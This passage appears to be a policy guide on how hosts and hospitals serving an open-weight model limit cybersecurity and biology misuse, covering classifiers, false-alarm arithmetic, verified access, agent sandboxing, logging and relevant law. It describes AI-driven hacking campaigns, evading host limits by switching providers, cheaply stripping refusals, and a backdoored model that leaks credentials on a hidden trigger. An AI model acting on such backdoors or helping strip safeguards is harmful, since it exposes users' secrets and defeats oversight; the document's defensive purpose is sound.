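Hosting gives access to people who lack the money or skill to run a very large model themselves, and the first argument for host limits is that a host can turn them away. Large attacks also leave traces. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, and a company that processes that much text for a customer can see their payment method and pattern of use. Finally, police can begin an investigation from a customer's account, which they can't do when someone runs an uncensored model on a private machine.

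Critics reply that a determined user will go elsewhere. Other hosts offer the same weights, routers switch between hosts, and a smaller model may be good enough. Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a harness that connects a language model to hacking tools and keeps track of the work. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the tool's documentation suggests that it works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. Many hosts offer that interface, so a blocked attacker may only need to change an address and a key. The tool's developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

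Whether the critics are right depends on how many people find a substitute, which a simple calculation makes visible:

people who lose access = people who need a host × share the limits catch × share who find no substitute

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 people who want to misuse Kimi K3 need a host, and that one host's limits would catch half of them. If three quarters of those 40 people move to another host, only 10 lose access to the model (80 × 0.5 × 0.25). If most hosts applied similar limits and only a quarter found another host, 30 would lose access. One careful host therefore achieves little by itself, because the share of people who can move depends on what its competitors do. Those who lose access to Kimi K3 may still have DeepSeek or a small model, so the benefit of the limits is the difference between what Kimi K3 and the substitute would have let them do.

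Today, a customer blocked by one service's filter can often find a substitute easily, such as the same weights at a host with no filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the model on a first-party service with a filter and at a third-party host that ran the official weights without one. The audit does not show how much the filter itself changes the answers, because the model's step-by-step reasoning was on in the first-party test and off in the third-party test.

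#### Cybersecurity

Li's account of why Chinese groups prefer DeepSeek is evidence that strict limits on closed models pushed some of them towards a weaker one. The misuse moved, which supports the critics, but the limits still left the attackers with less capable help.

Losing access to the most powerful models may not hurt such attackers much. Vapor Panda reached its targets with known techniques and a cheap model, and a group like that gains little from the six extra steps that Kimi K3 completes beyond GLM-5.2 in a simulated network. DeepSeek V4 costs $0.87 per million output tokens according to Fortune, about one seventeenth of the price of Kimi K3, so running an agent for days is far cheaper on the weaker model. A filter that covers only the most powerful models in a host's catalogue would therefore miss the kind of campaign that investigators have documented.

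Hosts can also respond too slowly. Microsoft found that in several cases a different group using ARTEX gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it, iTnews reports. A host that reviews flagged accounts the next morning would be too late for the first victim. It could still protect later ones, since CrowdStrike traced all of Vapor Panda's attacks over 11 days to a single controller. A classifier that blocks requests immediately would do more, but it has to distinguish an attacker's agent from a legitimate one. The amount of text used isn't enough to distinguish them, because programming agents and the continuous code scanning that Trilogy recommends to defenders also use enormous amounts.

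Limits on cybersecurity requests also harm defenders. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has a point about speed, but it is a weak argument for blocking the hospital's own analyst. When a host refuses to explain a script, it does far more harm to an analyst who has to get a new supplier approved during an incident than to an attacker who can easily switch hosts.

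Limits at hosts are therefore more useful against unskilled attackers than against skilled state groups, which have too many alternatives for any single host to matter. The limits can deter or slow people who would struggle to set up a model themselves, and can help investigators connect a campaign to an account. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence team called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers, and said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. If the share of unskilled attackers is growing, so is the share that hosts could stop.

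#### Biology

Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would need far fewer tokens than Vapor Panda used. A few long conversations might be enough, and they would look much like a student's or a vaccine researcher's. Traffic counts would show nothing unusual. Avoiding a host would also be cheaper, because someone who needs the model for only a day could rent a suitable server once. The argument from scale, a main reason for limits in cybersecurity, hardly applies to biology.

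Hosts have more time, however, to respond to biological misuse, because a person who has learned something dangerous from a model still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which may take months. Monitoring that is too slow to stop a three-hour intrusion could still help the authorities stop a biological attack, though a host with zero data retention gives up most of that chance.

In biology too, the model's size matters more if Anthropic is right that the greatest danger comes from models able to do long research tasks, because few people can run those models at home. An unskilled person who wants this kind of help would need a host, since small uncensored models would be a poor replacement. If the danger comes mainly from isolated facts, host limits accomplish much less, since a small model trained on unfiltered data may already contain them. The Counterfactual describes another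 route, training an open-weight model on specialist virology data, but someone skilled enough to do this probably depends less on a host.

Presumably very few people would attempt such an attack, but one success could do enormous harm. Partial limits in biology are therefore worthwhile even if they stop only a few people, whereas a cybersecurity filter that stops one attacker in ten leaves most of the damage in place. If attackers are that rare, almost everyone a biology filter stops will be a legitimate researcher. A narrow filter would block fewer of them than one that reacts to every mention of a pathogen.

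The reported misuse of open-weight models is almost entirely hacking, fraud and similar crimes, but biological misuse may go unreported because it is harder to detect. Intrusions leave evidence on the victim's machines, so CrowdStrike could reconstruct Vapor Panda's attacks without help from whoever ran the model. A person who asks a hosted model about a pathogen leaves evidence only with the host, and only if the host stores prompts.

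## Adding limits to an open-weight model you serve

A host that wants to catch misuse, or a hospital that runs its own copy of Kimi K3, has to add most of the limits itself. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on adding these limits, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies warn that organisations running open-weight models on their own infrastructure may have to supply the safety and security controls that a closed model's provider would handle.

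Microsoft and NVIDIA sort the risks into 30 types under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, the way people interact with AI, and bias. Dual-use requests are therefore only part of an operator's work. For misuse, they recommend controls that the operator can update quickly, such as filters on requests and answers, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, because retraining a model and releasing new weights may take too long when a new threat appears.

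A host has to rely more on the content of a request, and less on who sent it, than a hospital does. The hospital knows all its users and can discipline them, while a host may know only a customer's payment method and nothing about the people who use that customer's product.

### Write the policy first

A classifier needs rules to enforce, so the operator should write them before choosing software. The table is a starting point, and some of its divisions come from Anthropic's limits.

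| Field | Open to everyone | Open to verified roles | Closed to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Explaining a suspicious script, reviewing one's own code, writing rules that detect an attack | Writing an exploit for an authorised test, scanning compiled programs for flaws | Ransomware, bulk theft of data, attacks on systems without the owner's permission |
| Biology | Health questions, course material, designing ordinary diagnostic tests | Predicting how a virus escapes antibodies, designing proteins that bind to toxins | Help with making or releasing a biological weapon, or with disguising an order for hazardous DNA |

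The text of a request is often not enough to tell which column it belongs in. The policy should therefore state what evidence qualifies a request for the middle column, such as a signed authorisation for a security test or a laboratory's biosafety approval, and who checks that evidence.

In biology, the hardest decision is how much to move out of the first column. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue for concentrating on capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm rather than treating every generated sequence as equally worrying. Their review also suggests that models help more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. In one 2026 study, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In a randomised study of 153 people, models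 from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' laboratory work.

That pattern supports strict limits on sequence design and analysis and looser ones on general laboratory questions. But the laboratory study used models more than a year older than Kimi K3, and the review cites researchers who think such studies understate the risk. An operator should review these limits whenever it installs a stronger model.

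### Verify the model file

An operator who downloads weights from a public site may receive a copy that someone has altered. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise operators to "establish provenance before behavior", because testing a model's behavior cannot establish which model it is. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated the danger with an altered copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which leaked a project's credentials when it encountered a hidden trigger. An ordinary test would almost certainly miss such a trigger.

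The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, proposes model signing to detect changes to a model's files. The publisher computes a short fingerprint from the files and signs it with a private key. The operator computes the fingerprint again from the downloaded files and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints differ. If a developer publishes no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording the file's integrity as an open risk.

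A valid signature proves who published the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so a model that the developer had backdoored would still have a valid signature.

Developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can run any code they contain when loaded, and attackers have used this to hide malicious programs. A format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, avoids this problem. Researchers at F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, warn operators not to treat a repository's own scan as a guarantee that a file is safe.

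Many hosts compress a model before serving it, which changes its fingerprint. Microsoft and NVIDIA note that compressing, merging or further training a model can weaken its protections without harming its performance, so a routine quality check would not reveal the loss. The host should fingerprint its finished version and repeat its refusal tests on it. It should also protect the stored copy. RAND, a research organisation, recommends isolating where the weights are stored and regularly scanning the systems that manage them. Theft of a public model matters little because the weights are already available, but an intruder who replaced the file could change the answers every customer receives.

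### Place classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier on requests should check attached files and search results as well as the prompt, because the hazardous material may be there. A classifier on answers can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. Operators can add both kinds with existing software such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails.

If a classifier that checks the model's answers holds back all text until the answer is complete, the user has to wait. If the text appears as the model writes it, the user may read half of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. An operator can show text as it is written for most topics and hold it back when the request classifier has given a high score.

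Running a classifier takes little extra hardware compared with what a very large model needs. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, needs about 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, less than 1% of the size of Kimi K3's files.

A new classifier should run for a week or two without blocking anything, so that the operator can see what it would have stopped. The operator can also test it on the legitimate requests collected for testing endpoints. On 1 December, NVIDIA released a set of tools called Model Risk Bench. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), it covers finding a model's weaknesses, training the model to correct them and measuring the effect. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has added the Microsoft and NVIDIA risk list to its safety index, which tests harmful and legitimate requests together.

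### What openly available classifiers catch in biology

LatchBio tested six classifiers that anyone can download: Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard, Nemotron, Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. It used 73 tasks from the benchmark BioSecBench-Refusal, of which 33 hid a threat in ordinary-looking work and 40 were routine research. The team put each task's data file directly into the prompt, ran every classifier three times and took the majority verdict.

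| Classifier | Hidden threats caught | Routine tasks wrongly flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 76% | 55% | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 24% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 9% | 12% | −0.03 |
| Shieldstral (Mistral), strictest setting | 24% | More than half | Below −0.25 |

By Youden's J, calculated here from LatchBio's percentages, three of the four guard models did no better than chance (a score of 0). Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 14 of the 40 routine tasks and WildGuard 11. Llama Guard 4 had the best result, judging about 58% of all 73 tasks correctly, but allowing every request would have been correct for 55%.

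Adjusting the threshold cannot always fix a poor classifier. Shieldstral returns a score, and the operator decides how high it must be before a request counts as a violation. It gave the routine tasks an average score of 0.072, about fourteen times the 0.005 it gave the hidden threats. Because this ranking is backwards, lowering the threshold flags a few more threats but even more legitimate research. An operator can check for this quickly by scoring known good and bad examples and seeing which group scores higher.

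The test was hard because the threats were deliberately concealed. These classifiers might do much better on openly malicious requests, which general-purpose tools are built to recognise. Only Llama Guard 4 names biological weapons in its categories. Its 76% is based on just 33 threats, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 87% (95% Wilson interval). LatchBio tested classifiers that read only the request, so one that reads the model's answers might have caught some of the threats they missed.

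#### Why specialist data matters

Like the filters on closed services, these classifiers seem to have reacted to alarming names. Five of the six flagged a malaria gene drive (a genetic change designed to spread through mosquitoes), a toolkit for editing *Salmonella* and a study of a meningitis virus, all of which were defensive or basic research. Over the repeated runs, Llama Guard 4's weapons category flagged legitimate work 34 times and real threats three times. The model labeled most of the threats it caught "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the requests contained a script or a sequence file. It will probably miss threats that include neither.

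General-purpose training data often links Ebola to danger but rarely shows harmless and hazardous work on Ebola side by side. A specialist dataset would pair requests that involve the same organism, similar methods and similar files, with a biologist judging which one is hazardous. A classifier trained on these pairs can't rely on the organism's name, so it has to learn from the task itself.

Long stretches of genetic code can also break a classifier. WildGuard sometimes repeated a phrase or invented DNA letters instead of giving a verdict. Operators should decide in advance how to handle such output. Allowing these requests could let harmful ones through, and blocking them would stop routine genetics work, so sending them to a second check is usually better.

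A written policy helps less than one might expect. LatchBio gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that treated defensive work as safe if it provided no "uplift" (practical help) towards a weapon. The classifier identified the malaria gene drive as defensive but still flagged it, reasoning that any specific engineering design provides uplift. The wording made that mistake likely, because useful defensive research nearly always provides specific help. A better policy would name the permitted tasks and give an example of a permitted request and a prohibited one.

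Better wording would not have fixed the missed threats. In one case, gpt-oss-safeguard accepted the claim that a request was for crop research without examining the genetic construct. Examining it takes biological skill. Software that compares sequences with those of known pathogens can do part of this, but it misses hazardous designs that resemble nothing in its database.

### Count the false alarms

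Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier that looks accurate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a host receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would catch 9 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. These figures are invented, and the classifier's accuracy is far better than anything LatchBio measured.

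| Stage | Real cases flagged | False alarms | All flags | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 10 × 0.90 = 9 | 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 | 5,009 | About 1 in 557 |
| Second check on the flags | 9 × 0.95 ≈ 8.6 | 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 | 109 | About 1 in 13 |

If the host blocked every request the first classifier flagged, it would turn away 5,000 legitimate requests a day to stop nine harmful ones. If it had people review them at ten minutes each, it would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. The second check keeps 95% of the harmful requests and clears 98% of the legitimate ones, which reduces the review work to about 18 hours a day, or two to three reviewers. On average, it misses about half a harmful request a day, in addition to the one that the first classifier missed.

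The share of flags that are real follows from a short formula:

share real = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, and f is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags. With h at 0.00001, the second part of the sum is much larger than the first. Halving f from 0.5% to 0.25% almost doubles the share of flagged requests that are harmful, while raising c from 90% to 100% catches only one more harmful request a day. A host with a limited budget for improving its classifier should usually spend it on reducing false alarms.

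The second check also adds little cost, because it runs on only 0.5% of the traffic. Even if it cost 20 times as much per request as the first classifier, it would add only 10% to the classification bill. Only the flagged requests have to wait for it.

This depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. In LatchBio's test, different classifiers often flagged the same routine tasks, so a second classifier would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If the second check cleared half of the false alarms instead of 98%, reviewers would still face about 2,500 a day. A sequence search, the customer's verified role, or a larger model with a specialist policy would add new information.

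The average false-alarm rate also hides which customers are affected most. If 1% of the million requests were specialist biology, and Llama Guard 4 flagged them at the same rate as LatchBio's routine tasks, it would flag about 5,500 of them a day. A service with a tolerable overall rate can still be useless to a virology laboratory, so the host should measure the rate for each field separately.

Counting flags by account helps to sort them. Suppose 10,000 customers each send 100 requests in a day. If false alarms fell at random, only about 17 customers would receive four or more. In practice, false alarms will cluster on customers such as a vaccine laboratory, whose requests all mention a pathogen, so many flags on one account do not by themselves identify an attacker.

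A hospital that handles only 2,000 requests a day would get ten false flags from the first classifier at the same false-alarm rate, few enough for one person to read in a morning.

### Tie looser limits to verified people

The hospital can give its security team a separate account whose requests bypass the malware filter, and link that account to the staff directory so that access ends when someone leaves. The looser setting should depend on the account, never on a claim in the prompt. A host can do the same for customers it has vetted, much as closed developers do in their trusted access programmes, but it would need staff who can assess unfamiliar laboratories.

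In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions make that judgement. They model the scheme on banks, which must identify their customers and then watch for suspicious transactions. They argue that software cannot yet reliably predict whether a designed protein is dangerous, whereas a university already knows who its researchers are and what they work on.

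Under the proposal, the vaccine researcher applies through her university. The university confirms her identity, her role and the purpose of her work, and takes responsibility for vetting her. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and refuses anyone on government sanctions lists. For more dangerous models, it can set stricter requirements, such as a biosafety committee. The United States already divides responsibility in a similar way for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Federal law sets the rules and bars certain people, and registered laboratories control daily access.

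The host then screens what the model produces and tracks how each person's use changes. If the vaccine researcher generates sequences that resemble influenza proteins, the system flags them, a reviewer sees that they match her declared purpose, and her work continues. The same output from someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer review. Feldman and colleagues want people rather than software to decide on suspensions.

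The proposal lets a university or company sponsor an independent researcher, who has no institution to vouch for them. The sponsor checks both the person and the project, and puts its own standing at risk. Feldman and colleagues add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. That inference seems weak, because a university gains little from sponsoring a stranger and could lose its access if the stranger misbehaves, so it may well refuse a competent and honest applicant. Small companies, and scientists in countries whose institutions the host does not know, would face similar trouble.

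The proposal was written for specialised tools that design proteins and genomes. It argues for excluding people without an institution on the grounds that they have little reason to use such tools, and Feldman and colleagues contrast this with general-purpose chatbots. A host of Kimi K3 should therefore ask for an institution's backing only for the biology in the middle column of its policy and leave the rest open.

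Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme fails when people can run a tool themselves, and conclude that developers should not publish such tools. When weights are already public, a host's identity checks matter only for models that few customers could run at home, so they would have some effect for Kimi K3 and almost none for a small protein-design model. A hostile state could also pass these checks by setting up a front institution, and Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring.

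Users banned by one host can easily switch to another, which is the main weakness of limits at a single host. To address this, Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts share lists of people and institutions whose access they have revoked. But sharing lists would make mistakes much more harmful, because a researcher whom one host wrongly banned could lose access everywhere. The proposal leaves appeals to each host, so hosts that share a list should first agree on how to remove someone from it.

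### Restrict what an agent can reach

An agent can run code, search the web and change files, so the damage it can do depends largely on what it is connected to. Chan and colleagues point out that tools can make a system more capable than the model alone, and can let it give help the model would otherwise withhold. In one experiment they describe, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts that directed a laboratory robot, and the robot assembled DNA correctly.

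The hospital's malware analyst needs an agent that can open a suspicious script, but not one that can reach patient records. A sensible setup gives it:

- a disposable machine with no connection to the hospital's network
- internet access only to named addresses, or none at all
- credentials that open one system and expire within hours
- a person's approval before it deletes data, contacts an outside party, orders DNA or starts laboratory equipment

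These restrictions hold even if the model has a backdoor. A doctored model like ProjectDiscovery's cannot leak credentials the agent never had, and it cannot easily send anything out through a closed network.

A host controls only the tools it supplies, such as web search or a code sandbox. When a customer runs their own agent on their own machines, the host sees the agent's requests to the model but cannot restrict what the agent does next. Rate limits are the closest substitute for tool restrictions, and they should vary by account so that they do not stop defenders who scan code continuously.

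Newer tools examine an agent's individual actions. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控：英伟达推出 Model Risk Bench 模型风险评估套件*, a Chinese news report, lists contributions from Cisco that check tool calls and trace where a model came from. It also describes monitors that the interpretability company Goodfire is developing with NVIDIA to detect signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity, which could allow a more precise response than a refusal.

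### Keep logs for a stated time and name the reviewers

A reviewer can do little with a flag without the text that triggered it, so the operator has to keep some data. The least intrusive useful option is to keep the text of flagged exchanges and only basic records, such as times and flag counts, for the rest. This breaks a strict promise of zero data retention, so a host that has made that promise needs the customer's agreement or storage that the customer controls.

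Thirty days, which several providers use, is a reasonable starting point for how long to keep flagged cybersecurity requests. Biological misuse develops more slowly, so the operator may need to keep confirmed biology flags longer. The operator should publish the retention period, delete the text automatically when it ends, and record who has read the text. Logs also help improve the limits. CBS News reported that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards using what it learned from the biology misuse on its own service.

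For each kind of request, the policy should name a person to review flags and a deputy, and set a deadline. At the hospital, the head of security could review cybersecurity flags and the biosafety officer could review biology flags. The reviewers need authority to release a blocked answer, and a separate person should hear appeals.

Reviewers should read the request itself and not rely on the classifier's label. In LatchBio's test, Qwen3Guard labelled a request about a malaria gene drive "Sexual Content", and Llama Guard 4 labelled one about an Ebola diagnostic "Code Interpreter Abuse". A system that assigns flagged requests to reviewers by label would have sent both to the wrong specialist.

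Operators also have to keep the limits current. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise them to watch for new variants of the model, changes to the sites that distribute it, new kinds of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, notes that a self-run model may come without the provider's promise to cover claims over harmful answers, and recommends human review and documentation. An operator may later need those records to show that it took care.

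### What each control costs

The table compares the options for an operator who cannot afford all of them at once.

| Control | Delay for the user | Cost to the operator | Privacy | Legitimate work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on requests | Short | A small model runs on every request | Needs no stored text | Heavy in biology with general-purpose classifiers |
| Classifier on answers | Noticeable if it holds text back | A small model runs on every answer | Needs no stored text | Some answers stop halfway |
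| Second check | Only flagged requests wait | A stronger model runs on a small share of traffic | Can run without stored text | Recovers much of what the first check would block |
| Human review | Hours or days | Specialist staff | A person reads the text | Little, unless the answer was urgent |
| Verified roles | Days or weeks before first use, then none | Vetting and an up-to-date list | The operator holds identities and purposes | Falls on people without an institution |
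| Limits on tools and network | None for plain questions | Setup and maintenance | Less data can leave | Tasks that need open internet access |
| Logs of flagged requests | None | Storage and access control | A leak would expose sensitive text | Customers who need zero retention may leave |

The hospital should begin with verified roles and limits on its agents, which are easy to add because it already has a staff directory and controls its own network. A general-purpose biology classifier that blocked requests would mostly obstruct its researchers. The classifier could instead flag requests for the biosafety officer, who would have only a few to read each day.

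A host with thousands of unknown customers cannot start there. For cybersecurity, it could immediately block openly criminal requests, send doubtful ones to a second check, and allow exploit work for customers who show they are authorised to do it. For biology, it should not block requests automatically until it has a classifier that can distinguish hazardous from routine work in its own customers' requests. Until then, it can require verification for the narrow set of tasks in the middle column and have a specialist review flagged requests.

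## Checking what the law asks of hosts and customers

A host that served Kimi K3 without any of these controls would probably not break any AI law. As of 6 December 2026, no rule in force in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom required a host to limit cybersecurity or biology requests to a model another company developed. Most AI rules apply to the company that trained the model.

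Under ordinary criminal law, a host that knowingly helps a customer break into a network or make a biological weapon may commit an offence, but it has no general duty to look for such customers. US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material once they know of it. No comparable duty covers requests about malware or biological viruses.

| Place | Main rules in force | Whom they bind | Must a host limit cybersecurity or biology requests? |
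|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act rules on general-purpose models | The model's provider, normally its developer | No, unless the host has become a provider itself |
| United States, federal | Controls on remote access to advanced chips; a ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | Suppliers and operators of the chips; federal agencies | No |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Companies that train frontier models | No |
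| United Kingdom | No law specific to frontier AI | – | No |

### The European Union

The AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. Moonshot is therefore the provider of Kimi K3, even when a customer buys access from Baseten.

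Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes such risks when training took more than 10^25 operations, which is likely for a model of Kimi K3's size. Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks they must consider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, a provider must also decide who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks each risk, and must give those people enough money, staff and computing power. A host that only serves the model has none of these duties.

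Under the 2025 guidelines, a host becomes a provider if it trains the model further using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the host doesn't know the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, which is about 3.3 × 10^24.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the threshold. At $3 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $5,000 buys about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. A host could therefore sell an uncensored derivative in the EU without becoming its provider, although removing refusals matters far more for misuse than many changes that take more computation.

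Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, another company that builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway counts as the model's provider. Hosts and their customers should check the licence for such an exclusion.

### The United States

Federal safety measures for frontier AI are mostly voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on steps such as internal and external safety audits. The administration also reviews models before release. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, August 2026) says these reviews apparently excluded open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing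 smaller technology companies.

The federal rule closest to regulating hosts concerns who their customers are. Since 19 November, an export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted the use of advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, that is a warning sign the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

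The rule changes BIS policy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its export rules.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The user report on running Kimi K3 described a setup with 16 of them, so the rule is aimed at customers who rent enough capacity to train models or run large services. It doesn't restrict what anyone may ask a model, though a customer such as a hospital might still have to fill in a form about its owners.

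A second federal measure restricts a developer, DeepSeek. In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned the company's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to comply, but a private hospital could keep using DeepSeek's models through an American host.

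California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Tam explains in *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules. The law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that only serves Kimi K3 hasn't trained it. A host that does heavy further training should take legal advice, because computing used for later modifications counts toward the threshold.

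New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. California has passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent safety verifiers and a register of AI auditors. A host might hire one of these auditors to make its claims more credible, but neither law is about filtering requests.

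### The United Kingdom

The UK has no legislation specific to frontier AI safety, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes. The AI Security Institute, which tested Kimi K3, isn't a regulator, and its access to models depends on developers' cooperation.

Hosts have reason to ask a lawyer about section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing it is likely to be used for hacking. It is unclear how this applies to a model's answers, but a host that kept serving a customer after being warned about them would be taking a risk.

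### Bills and drafts

The US bills of late 2026 would put their main duties on developers.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who would have duties | Effect on a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; a sponsor released a summary of a revised version in November | Developers training models above 10^26 operations | Outside the scope unless it trains such a model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Frontier developers, which would need approval before releasing a model | No separate duties reported |
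| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | No separate duties reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Companies behind very expensive, high-earning systems | Might cover a very large host |

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The July version would require the largest developers to hire independent organisations to judge whether they control catastrophic risks well enough, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported in June that the draft the bill grew from already left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope.

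*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the other two major proposals. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The comparison mentions no duties for companies that host other developers' models.

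Either bill could still affect hosts indirectly. If a Chinese developer published weights without American approval, the regulator would have little power over the developer but a good deal over American companies selling access to the model. A host should check how each bill defines "release" and whether blocking a model also bars other companies from serving it.

The Kill Switch Act comes closest to naming hosts. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a duty on developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports two tests for coverage. One is that training cost more than $100 million. The other is that an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous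 year. Few hosts could earn that much from one open-weight model, and one that did could shut down only its own copy.

None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after enactment. The FRONTIER Act's revised summary, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act all leave room for stronger state laws, so a host would still have to track those.

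California may act first. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations, which are not law, for baseline standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown orders. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes standards that "all AI companies must follow", and that wording could include hosts if lawmakers kept it.

In the UK, the Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a new regulator would have the power to prohibit deployment and suspend services whose risks cannot be controlled. The committee also calls for stronger safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed. The power to suspend services could apply directly to hosts, while the developer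 would be responsible for safeguards before release.

A draft rule that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October would instead ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that "world-leading" language models could also face restrictions on overseas deployment. Such a rule could not take back weights that foreign hosts already have, but it might stop them from obtaining the next Kimi or DeepSeek model, or leave them with a version trained on less cyber data, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

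### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The seven-month investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei. American carriers bought its network equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The chairmen also cite attacks in the autumn on several of South Korea's largest financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

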